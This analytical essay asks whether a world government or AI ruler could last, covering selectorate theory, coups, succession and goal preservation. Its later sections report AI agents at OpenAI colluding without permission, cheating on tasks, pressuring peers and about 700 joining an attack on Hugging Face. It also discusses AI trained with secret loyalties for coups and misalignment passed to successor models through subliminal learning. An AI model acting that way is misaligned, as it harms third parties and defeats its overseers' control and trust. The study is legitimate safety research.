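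Some of his mechanisms would work without a singleton, so the figure is not the probability of a lasting one. Star systems might be so easy to defend that their first distribution became permanent, or AGI-enforced treaties might bind powers that kept their own governments. In those cases the future would be largely fixed but multipolar.

Other mechanisms favour a singleton only if one actor is already ahead. For example, once a civilisation has discovered nearly every useful technology, new inventions can no longer upset the existing order. That would protect a world government from new challengers, but it would protect a stable balance between two rivals just as well.

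### Competition as the weak point

Holden Karnofsky relied on the idea of lock-in when he argued, in a series of essays, that this century might be the most important in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky (2021) called his treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and tried to explain why earlier rulers had failed to keep their societies from changing. He suggested that leaders died, generations replaced one another, governments could monitor only a little of what went on, and droughts or shortages disrupted their plans. Many governments also wanted to improve things rather than preserve them.

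He thinks advanced technology could remove all these causes of change, especially in a society of "digital people", minds like ours that run on computers. Whoever controlled the computers could observe everything in such a society and program it to return to an earlier state if anything important changed.

Competition between societies is harder to remove. A government with complete control at home could still be attacked from abroad, and better technology would help the attackers too. Hanson had emphasised this in a critique of Karnofsky's series. Karnofsky concedes that competition might keep the world changing indefinitely, but suggests three ways the competition could end. The first country to automate research might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead and take over. The major powers might instead divide the galaxy and enforce the division, or space settlements might be easier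 to defend than to attack.

Only a takeover clearly produces a singleton. A division of the galaxy might produce one if a common authority enforced the division, whereas strong defences would keep the powers separate. Karnofsky's replies therefore support the idea of lasting societies in general more than they support the singleton hypothesis.

He also argues that a society that has avoided lock-in so far can still choose it later, whereas a few years under a government that wants lock-in might be enough to establish it for good. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make a similar point about stable states in general. If a society has a constant 1 per cent chance per century of entering a permanent state, its chance of never entering one in a million years is about 2 in 10^44. A small risk per century, which would eventually destroy an ordinary world government, would therefore also make it almost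 certain that society enters some permanent state.

The argument works only if permanent states exist and the chance of entering one doesn't fall toward zero over time. It also gives no reason to expect one permanent state over another. Extinction is permanent, and a galaxy of independent powers that cannot conquer one another might be too. Karnofsky also considers a future of "true dynamism", in which people deliberately preserve diversity and unpredictability. Such a society might need lasting protections against takeover to stay that way for billions of years, and those protections would be a limited form of lock-in.

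### Hanson's objections and the premises they test

In a 2022 review on Overcoming Bias, Hanson disputed that immortality would keep values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age as bodies do, but programmers keep changing it and it "consistently rots". He also doubted that an AGI would store its values in a separate module that learning didn't change.

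In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson asks whether global governance would decay as firms, legal systems and empires tend to. The comparison with firms and nations is weak, because they depend on people who grow old, disagree and leave, and an AGI-based institution need not depend on them. Software is a stronger comparison. An old program on a preserved computer still does what it always did, but it becomes useless, mainly because everything around it changes, which error correction can't prevent. To avoid this, an institution could halt change everywhere, as *AGI and Lock-in* suggests, or it could keep revising its systems and accept some risk that their values would shift.

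Finnveden and his co-authors agree with Hanson that an AGI's values might not be separate from the rest of its thinking, but they argue that an institution can be more stable than any single AI within it, because it can compare copies with different experiences and go back to earlier versions. These methods work well against random changes, but less well if the same discovery leads every copy to the same new conclusion. The institution would then have to keep its systems from learning of the discovery or let its values change.

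Hanson's other main objection is that immortality doesn't explain how one being would come to dominate the others, since immortal beings could compete with one another forever. He thinks the only scenario MacAskill mentions that could lead to dominance is a very fast takeoff by a single AI, which he doubts will happen. *AGI and Lock-in* doesn't need that scenario, because it assumes dominance and also allows for an institution that most of the major powers create by agreement. But if neither a sudden breakthrough nor an agreement happens, its argument about what a dominant institution could do never applies.

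Hanson also worries that a central power strong enough to regulate competition, even one meant to give humanity time for moral reflection, could lock in values itself. In criticizing MacAskill's proposals this way, he assumes that a central power could be very hard to undo, so his criticism is not an objection to the claim that singletons could last.

The argument therefore depends much more on lasting alignment and uncontested dominance than on data storage or protection from asteroids. Alignment and dominance also depend on each other. A dominant institution can take its time over alignment because nobody can overtake it. But an actor that became dominant by winning an AI race would have built its systems while competitors were close behind, with little time to work on alignment. By the time it could test those systems thoroughly, it would already depend on them without having established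 that they were aligned, and it might have to use them to do the testing.

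## Factions inside the ruling agency

A world ruler who had defeated every foreign rival would still need people to collect taxes, guard buildings and carry out orders. Any of them could stop obeying, and enough of them acting together could replace the ruler. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a regime that largely avoids this problem by giving the work to loyal AI systems. Until machines can do all of that work, a world ruler would face the same problem as any dictator today.

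### What keeps supporters loyal

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors offer one account of this loyalty, called selectorate theory, in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the ruler, or could be called on for support. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. In a military dictatorship, the selectorate might be the officer corps and the winning coalition a few dozen generals.

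A ruler with a small coalition can cheaply reward its members with money, monopolies and jobs. If the coalition includes millions of people, each member's share of these private rewards is too small to matter, and the ruler does better to spend on things everyone can use, such as roads and courts.

Supporters' loyalty depends on the size of the ruler's coalition (W) relative to the selectorate (S). A rival who takes power also needs a coalition, but doesn't have to keep the people who helped him or her win. A supporter who defects therefore has roughly a W/S chance of a place in the new ruler's lasting coalition.

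A simplified version, which leaves out public goods, shows what this is worth to the ruler. Suppose that the ruler has revenue R each year and pays each supporter v. A rival can offer each defector an equal share of the first year's revenue, R/W, but after that the defector gets v only with probability W/S. If supporters value next year's money at δ times this year's, they stay loyal when

v/(1 − δ) ≥ R/W + δ(W/S)v/(1 − δ).

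The ruler must therefore spend at least this fraction of revenue on supporters:

(1 − δ)/(1 − δW/S).

With δ = 0.9, a ruler who needs the support of 1 per cent of the selectorate has to spend about 10 per cent of revenue on those supporters, while a ruler who needs half the selectorate has to spend about 18 per cent. Rulers therefore benefit from having many people who could replace their supporters, and a world ruler could recruit from all of humanity. But this works only if supporters are easy to replace. A general who alone can command the missile forces can demand much more.

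### Why insiders remove most dictators

Supporters do often turn on rulers, as Milan Svolik shows in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012). He collected data on 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office between 1946 and 2008 other than by natural death or a constitutional process such as an election or hereditary succession. For 303 of them, he could establish how they fell:

| How the leader lost power | Number | Share |
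|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders removed them | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Stepped down under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik counts all 205 removals by insiders as coups, whether or not soldiers carried them out. One of these removals was Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964.

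These figures are compatible with selectorate theory, because they show who removed the dictators who fell, not how long a typical dictator lasted. They also don't show how often states broke apart. A world dictatorship could go through many palace coups and remain a singleton. Factions would threaten its unity mainly if each controlled enough armed force to hold out against the others.

Svolik thinks dictators and their allies struggle to share power because no independent authority can enforce their agreements, and because either side can always use violence to settle a dispute. A ruler can promise to respect the allies' share of power and later take some of it. The allies' only real deterrent is to threaten a rebellion, which might fail.

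Suppose that the allies hold 50 per cent of the power and the ruler takes 5 points from them. A rebellion would restore their 50 per cent if it succeeded, but they would lose everything if it failed. If they have an 80 per cent chance of success, rebelling is worth 0.8 × 50 = 40 to them on average, which is less than the 45 they still hold, so they give in. This leaves them weaker. If the ruler then takes another 5 points and their chance of success has dropped to 70 per cent, rebelling is worth only 35, which is less than the 40 they would have left, so they give in again. If their chance had been 95 per cent at the start, they would have rebelled, because 47.5 is more than 45.

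Svolik calls a ruler whose allies can still threaten a rebellion a contested autocrat, and one who has become too strong for them an established autocrat. He expects few rulers to become established, since they must first take power from their allies several times without being overthrown. Those who do are safe from their inner circle. Saddam Hussein, for example, fell to a foreign army, Muammar Qaddafi fell to an uprising, and Stalin died of a stroke.

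Some regimes share power for longer. Svolik credits formal bodies such as the Politburo Standing Committee in China, which meet regularly under fixed rules. Regular meetings let allies see what the ruler is doing, so a misunderstanding is less likely to turn into a confrontation, and fixed rules mean that everyone notices if the ruler breaks them.

A singleton can't escape the first of Svolik's two conditions by appealing to a higher authority, because there is none. Any court or guard that enforces agreements within the ruling group has to be part of the singleton, and it can't protect the ruler's allies if the ruler controls it.

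### When no foreign power can back a faction

Foreign powers directly removed only 16 of the 303 rulers who fell in Svolik's data, but they also help coups they don't carry out, by paying conspirators, promising to recognise a new government or offering refuge if the plot fails. In the selectorate example, a foreign sponsor that matched the state's revenue for one year would double what a rival could offer, so the ruler would have to spend about 20 per cent of revenue on supporters instead of 10. With no foreign powers left, a world ruler would never have to compete with such an offer.

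But conspirators have often removed leaders without foreign help. According to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a study of coups, the Archigos dataset of political leaders records about 145 irregular exits from office between 1945 and 2015. More than half are classed as removals by soldiers or other government insiders without foreign support. The dataset's compilers may have missed secret support, so the true share may be lower.

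The absence of foreign powers could also make factions more dangerous. Fear of invasion gives allies a reason to put off their quarrels, and a world ruler couldn't use that fear to hold them together. Losers would have nowhere to flee, which would deter some people from conspiring, but an official who already expected arrest would have less to lose by fighting. A threatened ruler would also have no foreign patron to call on.

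Removing foreign rivals would probably help a ruler somewhat, but it would not eliminate the most common cause of a dictator's fall.

### Surveillance and unrest in China

AI is already changing how governments deal with the people they rule. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied facial recognition in China to test whether autocrats and AI companies strengthen each other. They combined data on AI firms with records of 9,267 instances of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog.

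Beraja and colleagues found that local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest in their area, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts then innovated more, both for the government and for commercial customers. The researchers conclude that AI helps keep the regime in power and that the regime's spending helps AI companies advance.

This is evidence that surveillance can reduce protest, at least in one country whose state was already strong. The unrest data came from a database of events in the news, so the effect would look larger than it was if new surveillance also discouraged people from reporting protests. More importantly for a singleton, the study measured only unrest among the public. Popular uprisings removed only about a tenth of the dictators in Svolik's data, and cameras in a public square don't stop generals from plotting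 in private. A ruler could use AI to watch the generals too, but would then depend on whoever ran that system.

### Soldiers and officials who need no persuading

AI could matter more by replacing the people a ruler depends on, because an army of obedient robots would keep shooting when human soldiers might refuse. When crowds turned against the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu in December 1989, he ordered his security forces to disperse them. As protests spread, the army refused to go on using force, and he was under arrest within three days.

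Jean-Paul Carvalho's *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) extends this point to the economy. Elites have historically needed ordinary people as workers and soldiers, which gave those people some bargaining power. Capable AI and robots could end this dependence, leaving elites with less reason to fund public education or support a basic income. Carvalho, an economist, presents this as unlikely but catastrophic. It would require machines that can do both physical and office work, and a small number of owners who keep control of them.

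Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply similar reasoning to the seizure of power in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for Forethought. Past coups needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom could refuse or raise the alarm. The report describes three ways AI could remove this check. A head of state could openly build AI systems loyal only to that leader and use them in the army and civil service. Someone at an AI company could train systems to have secret loyalties, which the government might then deploy without knowing about them. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup or develop new weapons.

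Suppose each person a conspirator approaches has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the secret. If the plot needs 20 people, the chance that nobody betrays it is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. If AI systems replace most of these people and the plot needs only 3, the chance is about 73 per cent. Once the conspirators are in power, the same systems protect them, because opponents can't persuade an army of AI systems to change sides.

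In an existing singleton, automation protects whoever controls the AI systems, but it also lets a small faction take over everything at once by gaining control of them. Today, an officer who wins over one regiment still has to deal with the others, but if there is only a single AI army, no other regiments can resist someone who alters its instructions.

Selectorate theory also suggests that the fewer supporters a ruler depends on, the more valuable each one becomes to a rival. A world ruler with $10 trillion in revenue and 10,000 essential supporters could lose them to a rival who offered each $1 billion. If only ten engineers were essential, the rival could offer each of them $1 trillion. Automation removes this problem completely only if the ruler needs no one's cooperation, not even that of the people who maintain and update the AI.

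Davidson and his co-authors recommend building AI systems that refuse to help with coups, checking them for secret loyalties, and dividing access to the most powerful systems among several groups. A singleton could use the same measures. An AI army that obeyed a constitution and refused unlawful orders, even from the head of state, would give the ruling group the enforcer that Svolik says dictatorships lack. Neither the ruler nor the allies could then safely seize the other's share. But they would still have to agree on who could change the army's instructions, and they could fight over that.

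### Copies of one mind

An AI that ruled directly might seem immune to factions, especially if it governed through copies of itself. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) examines this idea for emulations, programs that imitate particular human brains closely enough to do the same work. He argues that related emulations could form a superorganism, a group whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for its shared aims.

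On this argument, the owner of an emulation could save its state when it was rested and alert, start a copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. This might multiply output several times, but only if the copies accepted deletion. In a competitive market, owners would keep making copies until wages barely covered the cost of the computers. Even a modest productivity advantage would then let emulations that accepted deletion undercut and eventually replace those that didn't.

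The same method could keep officials loyal. A government could thoroughly test a saved emulation, make billions of copies to staff its army, police and bureaucracy, and replace each copy with a fresh one before its views could change. Shulman thinks there could be one such copy for every other resident. He points out that these officials could uphold a liberal democratic constitution as easily as a permanent totalitarian regime.

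Several superorganisms could also join to form a singleton. Each would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, and every team member would have its own way of raising the alarm if another superorganism broke the agreement. This singleton would have factions from the beginning and would depend on inspection, because its members would belong to separate lines of copies with different loyalties and values.

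Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that shared values are less useful and harder to achieve than Shulman supposes. Even minds with exactly the same values can coordinate badly. The parts of a brain are better integrated than the members of a family, and a small team is more united than a nation. If unity were easy to achieve at every scale, evolution and business competition should have produced more of it in large groups.

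He also objects to the constant replacement of copies. Workers get better at a job by adapting to it, and there may be no easy way to merge what thousands of specialised copies have learned into one mind. A government that keeps restoring the same saved version loses much of this learning. Property rights and contracts could provide most of the gains from cooperation without requiring devotion to a group. For example, an emulation could agree before its creation to stop running when it could no longer pay for its computer.

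Hanson's objections are strongest against the claim that competition would produce a world-sized superorganism. He says Shulman has shown at most that organisations of emulations might be somewhat larger than today's. The objections are weaker grounds for expecting an existing singleton to split, because an authority with no competitors could accept less efficient officials in exchange for loyalty. They still suggest that factions might form as officials learn and drift apart. A ruler could reset the officials, but they would then repeatedly lose what they had learned.

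### When identical goals conflict

Two copies of a mind can have identically worded goals and still be enemies. If each wants "me to rule the world", their goals conflict because "me" refers to a different copy in each case. A goal like world peace avoids this conflict because it is the same whichever copy holds it. A reader of Hanson's post similarly argued that emulations that all believed the individual came first would share a value but gain no unity from it.

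Copying an ambitious dictator would produce several rival dictators. The dictator might agree beforehand to let a coin toss decide which copy rules, but the losing copy would be just as ambitious and would have no reason to accept the result unless something forced it to.

Shulman's superorganisms avoid this conflict if their members don't care which copy survives. Some people already hold similar views. He cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted, or leaned towards, the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Shulman notes that this belief is different from caring about another copy that exists alongside you. Other members might fear deletion but accept it as a soldier accepts death for a country.

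He adds that an emulation which cared only about its own descendants would want them to care about one another. If emulation A plans to make copies B and C and cares equally about both, it will usually be better off if they don't fight, so it has a reason to alter their motives in advance. But this wouldn't reconcile A with existing copies, and it requires a reliable way to alter motives.

*AGI and Lock-in* points out that most people will always want things besides serving an institution, such as survival and status, whereas an AI designed from scratch might never have such self-regarding goals. Engineers would have to solve alignment to build such an AI.

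Even copies without personal ambition could be loyal to one another and disloyal to the institution they serve. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 human officers, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of joining a coup. About ten will join, and the other 990 can stop them. If the officers are copies that all respond to the same situation in the same way, there is a 99 per cent chance that none will join and a 1 per cent chance that all will. This eliminates small conspiracies, but adding more copies cannot reduce the risk that all of them join. Using several different designs would restore some independence, but would also make it easier for the designs to form rival factions.

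### Cooperation among OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI cooperated on a large scale without permission. The independent research organisation METR investigated with help from a researcher at Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart during a test of their hacking skills. The agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

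Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and they worked together to find ways to cheat. They divided up the work and developed conventions for claiming jobs and telling one another to stop. One agent gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the agents it instructed often delegated parts of the work to others. Sometimes coordination broke down and the agents came into conflict.

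The behaviour resembled that of Shulman's superorganisms in one respect, because some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to get information for the group. Others recruited volunteers for these experiments, sometimes with considerable pressure. Many of the volunteers had little to lose, since the recruiters often looked for agents that had little computing budget left or believed they could no longer earn a valid score.

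The agents cooperated with one another more readily than they obeyed the company running them. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active when the attack began joined it. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but they expected the group's research to be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". A ruler who staffed a government with similar systems could not assume that their willingness to cooperate would make them loyal to it.

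The incident provides very little evidence about whether such a group could rule for long. The agents were trying to get passing scores, and one agent's success didn't prevent another's, so even agents that cared only about their own scores had reason to share what they learned. Supreme power is different, because only one party can hold it. The agents never had to divide territory or choose a ruler. They also came from several models, so the case isn't a clean test of how copies of one mind behave.

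METR also had only six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI tools, which it calls often unreliable, to analyse the transcripts. The period it studied ended on 13 July, less than a week after the agents began to communicate. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment, probably because of something outside their control, and activity fell sharply.

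## Succession from one ruler or system to the next

Even a ruler who keeps every faction in check will die, and a ruling AI system may one day need to replace itself with a better version. The singleton might split during either transfer of power, or it might stay whole under a successor with different aims.

### The dilemma of naming an heir

A dictator who names no heir gives supporters a reason to desert. They stay loyal because they expect rewards, and a dying ruler can't promise that the next one will keep rewarding them. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) explain in *Delivering Stability* that the elite will anticipate a power struggle and prepare for it. Someone may attempt a coup while the ruler is still alive, because the first to succeed is likely to attract everyone else's support.

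Naming an heir lets the elite know whom to back, but it endangers the ruler, because the heir takes power as soon as the ruler dies and the title helps him build a following in the meantime. John Herz called this the crown-prince problem in 1952.

The economist Gordon Tullock suggested that hereditary rule eases the dilemma, because a son is much younger than his father and can still expect a long reign if he waits. Suppose that everyone lives to 65 and that an heir cares only about his years on the throne. The ruler is 47, so he has 18 years left. A son of 25 will rule for 22 years if he waits. If he tries to seize the throne now, he will rule for 40 years if he succeeds and none if he fails, so he should try only if his chance of success is above 22/40, or 55 per cent. A brother of 37 would rule for 10 years if he waited and 28 if he seized the throne now, so a 36 per cent chance is enough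 for him.

In general, an heir who is D years younger than a ruler with r years left should strike if his chance of success is greater than

D/(D + r).

The formula leaves out affection and the fear of execution, both of which would make heirs more patient.

### Succession rules in European monarchies

Kokkonen and Sundell tested Tullock's idea on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Under primogeniture, the eldest son inherited. In elective monarchies, the elite chose a king, usually from the royal family. Under agnatic seniority, the ruler's oldest brother inherited before any of his sons. Kokkonen and Sundell counted a monarch as deposed if domestic opponents murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war.

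| | Primogeniture | Election | Agnatic seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Share deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign (years) | 21.6 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| Average age gap to successor (years) | 22.3 | 15.3 | 9.6 |

Monarchs under primogeniture also reigned longer, which gave their opponents more time to act. Dividing the average reign by the share deposed gives about one deposition per 135 years of rule under primogeniture, one per 25 under election and one per 16 under agnatic seniority.

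Some of this difference may come from timing. Few states practised primogeniture in the year 1000, and Europe's monarchs became safer over the following centuries. Manuel Eisner found that 1.1 rulers were murdered per 100 years of rule in the eleventh century, compared with 0.19 in the eighteenth. Kokkonen and Sundell therefore controlled for time trends, parliaments and the age of the state, and also compared monarchs of the same state under different rules. They conclude that primogeniture substantially reduced the risk of deposition.

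Successions could also cause civil wars. Opalo (2020), in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, quotes a study of 28 states over 800 years that found a substantial rise in civil wars after monarchs died naturally. Political unrest doesn't usually determine when a monarch dies of illness, so the rise is good evidence that succession itself was a cause. Wars over the succession became much rarer once hereditary monarchies replaced elective ones. According to OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022), successions also led to wars between states.

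A large family could help a monarch or threaten him. Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues (2021) found in *Blood Is Thicker than Water* that relatives on the whole protected monarchs from the rest of the elite. Female relatives reduced the danger from both inside and outside the family, while male relatives mainly reduced the danger from outside.

Many states began with election or inheritance by brothers, even though primogeniture was much safer. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* explains that these rules produced adult kings who were readier for battle. A world ruler would have no foreign wars to prepare for and could choose a succession rule purely for its stability. But rivalry between states also helped primogeniture spread. By 1801, every European monarchy had either adopted it or, like Poland, fallen to foreign enemies. A singleton with a bad rule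 would face no such pressure to change it.

Primogeniture is also a poor way to preserve a founder's aims, because the eldest son inherits power regardless of his beliefs. A dynasty could keep a singleton united for centuries while its policies changed with every reign.

### After Stalin and Mao

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was the great weakness of twentieth-century totalitarian states. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he points out that Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, and that their governments were very secure even while they starved millions of people. Reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good, because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

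Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle to replace Stalin, killed far fewer people than Stalin had and released most of the slave labourers. Other leading Communists later removed him and stopped public discussion of the Party's mistakes. But as the leadership aged, it became harder for the Party to find a reliable veteran of the Stalin years to lead it, and in 1985 it chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev. His moderate reforms grew beyond his control, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. In China, Deng Xiaoping came to power after Mao died in 1976 and a brief struggle followed. He let farming return to private hands in practice and moved gradually toward a market economy.

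The Soviet Union and China both changed their aims, but only the Soviet Union broke apart. China remained a dictatorship under the same party. So these cases are better evidence that succession changes a state's aims than that it breaks the state apart.

Caplan thinks the heirs lost faith mainly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Senior officials were the most exposed to this comparison because they were the most likely to travel abroad. A regime could shut out the world, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but it would then fall behind its rivals in technology and military power. A totalitarian world government could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and its future leaders would have no better society to compare it with.

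He also expects technology to help with choosing heirs. He thinks the real threat is a secret sceptic who rises through the party. Brain scans or genetic tests might identify such people before they got near the top, but he thinks better surveillance of the public would do little to stop them.

But Stalin's heirs also had reasons at home to change course. He had killed many senior Communists, so the survivors had a personal interest in ending the terror, whatever they knew about life in the West. If that was the main cause, a world dictatorship would have the same trouble with its heirs. There have been too few totalitarian successions to settle this, and Caplan treats the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one observation.

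Ordinary dictatorships usually survive the loss of a leader. *When Dictators Die* (2016) found that 11 of the world's 55 dictators were 69 or older, but predicted that their deaths would leave their systems in place. Rules for orderly succession may be less durable. According to the magazine Prospect, Deng Xiaoping introduced term limits and a more collective leadership so that China would avoid another struggle like the one after Mao's death. Xi Jinping has since abandoned both.

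Caplan gave a 5 per cent probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand, as he recounts on Econlib (2008). He admits that the number involves guesswork. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives less than 1 per cent, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Neither figure is an estimate for singletons in general, because a lasting singleton need not be totalitarian.

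### Would an ageless dictator rule forever?

A ruler who never aged might avoid the problem of succession. Caplan has estimated an 80 per cent chance that an ageless Stalin would still be ruling Russia. *AGI and Lock-in* contrasts his view with an analysis by Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, which suggests that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years.

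The paper describes Sandberg's results as forthcoming and points to his earlier comments in a podcast interview, *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). Sandberg said he had been "playing around with a little statistical model" of political leaders. He used a Cox model, which estimates how factors such as age alter the risk of an event at each point in time, to estimate how long leaders would last if they didn't age. The average reign was about 12 years or more to begin with, so four more years is an increase of up to a third.

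By his account, new dictators run a high risk of losing power because they still have many enemies. The risk falls as they get rid of competitors, then slowly rises again, partly because of age. Relatively few die at home in bed, and most are removed by the people around them. Svolik likewise found that insiders were responsible for most of the removals he studied.

An average can hide a few very long reigns, however. If every ageless dictator had the same constant risk of falling and ruled for an average of 16 years, only about 0.2 per cent would last a century. But some rulers are much safer than others, and existing records can't show how safe the safest are. A ruler with a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling each year has a 96 per cent chance of lasting 40 years, while one with a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling has a 99.6 per cent chance. The two would look almost identical in the records, but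 without ageing the first would rule for an average of 1,000 years and the second for 10,000.

Sandberg's average is therefore compatible with Caplan's claim about Stalin, who was unusually secure. But Caplan's figure doesn't imply permanent rule. An 80 per cent chance of surviving from 1953 to 2018 equals a risk of about 0.34 per cent a year. At that rate, Stalin would have about a 3 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years.

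Ending ageing would also change how subordinates behave, in ways that can't be determined from past data. If the ruler will never die naturally, an ambitious deputy gains nothing by waiting. In the formula for the patient heir, r becomes unlimited, so the chance of success needed to justify a coup falls to zero. But a deputy who also expected to live for thousands of years would have far more to lose from a failed plot. Nyrup reports in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that the average age of dictators has already risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55.

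### Why an AI system would care about its successor

An AI ruler need not age, but it might still want a successor if a new design could pursue its goals more effectively. It would have a large advantage over a king because it could try to choose what its successor wanted.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that most goal-directed systems would try to keep their goals unchanged, because an agent judges every plan by the goals it has now. A book-loving agent, for example, has a reason to refuse an alteration that would make it enjoy burning books. The altered agent would be perfectly content, but it would burn books, which the present agent wants to prevent. For the same reason, the present agent should avoid building a successor that burns books.

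Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), calls this reason goal-content integrity. He thinks it may matter more to software than survival does, since an agent that cares only about results can accept being replaced by another that will pursue the same results. He allows for exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals to win other agents' trust or one that has preferences about what its own goals should be.

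If a ruling system and its successor shared an impersonal goal such as world peace, the crown-prince problem would largely disappear, as it would between copies of one mind. The successor would gain nothing by taking power early unless it would keep the peace better, and in that case the older system should want to step aside. The two could still disagree about which would keep the peace better.

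These arguments apply to agents that have fairly consistent goals and plan for the future. They explain why such an agent has a reason to preserve its goals, but not how it could tell whether a successor really shares them.

### The Löbian obstacle

A more capable successor is hard to check because its predecessor can't predict everything it will do. A weak chess player may be confident that a grandmaster will win without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves. If the weak player could predict them all, the grandmaster's extra skill would be of no use.

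*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, examines this problem for an idealised agent, A, that relies on mathematical proof. A reasons in a formal system, T (a set of axioms and rules of inference), and takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe for A's goal. A aims to build a smarter successor, B, that reasons in T and follows the same rule.

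1. A doesn't know which actions B will choose, but it knows that B will take an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe.
2. To approve B, A must show that those actions really will be safe.
3. A therefore needs to prove, within T, that if T proves an action safe, then it is safe. It needs this for actions it hasn't yet examined.
4. Löb's theorem says that if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", T must already prove P.
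5. So A can establish its trust in B's proof about a particular action only if T already proves that action safe. If T could establish such trust for every statement, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

The proof of the theorem uses a self-referential sentence L, which states "if T proves L, then P". It also assumes that T proves "if T proves P, then P". The following argument can be carried out inside T. If T proves L, then T proves "if T proves L, then P". T also proves that it proves L, so it proves P, and by the assumption P is true. Therefore, if T proves L, then P. This is what L states, so T proves L, and P follows.

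A would be unable to approve B by this method even if they had the same goal and equally sound reasoning, so A's inability to approve B does not show that B is unsafe.

One partial remedy is to give each successor a weaker formal system. T₁ is T₀ plus the assumption that T₀ is reliable, T₂ is T₁ plus the assumption that T₁ is reliable, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve one that uses T₉₉, but after a hundred replacements the agent uses T₀ and can't approve another like itself. A singleton that replaced its ruling system once a year could start with T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ and continue for a million years, so the limit may not matter much in practice. The result is still odd, because each agent must trust its successor's reasoning less than its own.

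Other remedies let an agent trust successors as strong as itself, but too much trust causes another problem. In Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox, an agent has to press a button at some point. Each agent leaves the job to its successor, confident that the successor will make sure it gets done, so no agent ever presses the button.

Another approach uses probability instead of proof. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and gradually comes to trust its own later judgements. If it learns that it will later assign a statement a probability of at least 90 per cent, it should, roughly, assign it at least about 90 per cent now. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees hold only in the long run.

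Practical systems may not need such proof. People appoint successors without proving that they will behave well, and AI developers rely on tests. An AI ruler could accept a successor once it was confident enough that the benefits outweighed the risk. The Löbian obstacle would then be a gap in the theory of self-trust, but it would not prevent anyone from building a successor.

Without proof that each successor will have the right goals, small risks accumulate. If each replacement has a 0.1 per cent chance of producing a successor with the wrong goals, the chance of at least one failure in a thousand replacements is 63 per cent. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes keeping earlier versions, which would allow a singleton to reverse a mistake if it noticed the mistake while those versions could still act on it.

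### What one model passes to the next

AI systems already help to build their successors. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, writes much of the company's code. But writing code doesn't mean that a model can choose its successor's goals.

A model can influence a successor without anyone intending it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le, James Chua and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that was not purely numbers in the required format, then trained a "student" copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent before training.

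A more harmful trait, misalignment, passed from teacher to student in the same way. The researchers trained a teacher model to be misaligned and removed numbers with bad associations from its output. A student trained on the remaining numbers still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10 per cent of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of normal teachers. Inspecting the training data would not have revealed the misalignment.

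If a singleton replaces one AI ruler with another, the old ruler might pass on its values even if the people supervising the change wanted to alter them. It might also pass on a flaw that neither it nor they had noticed.

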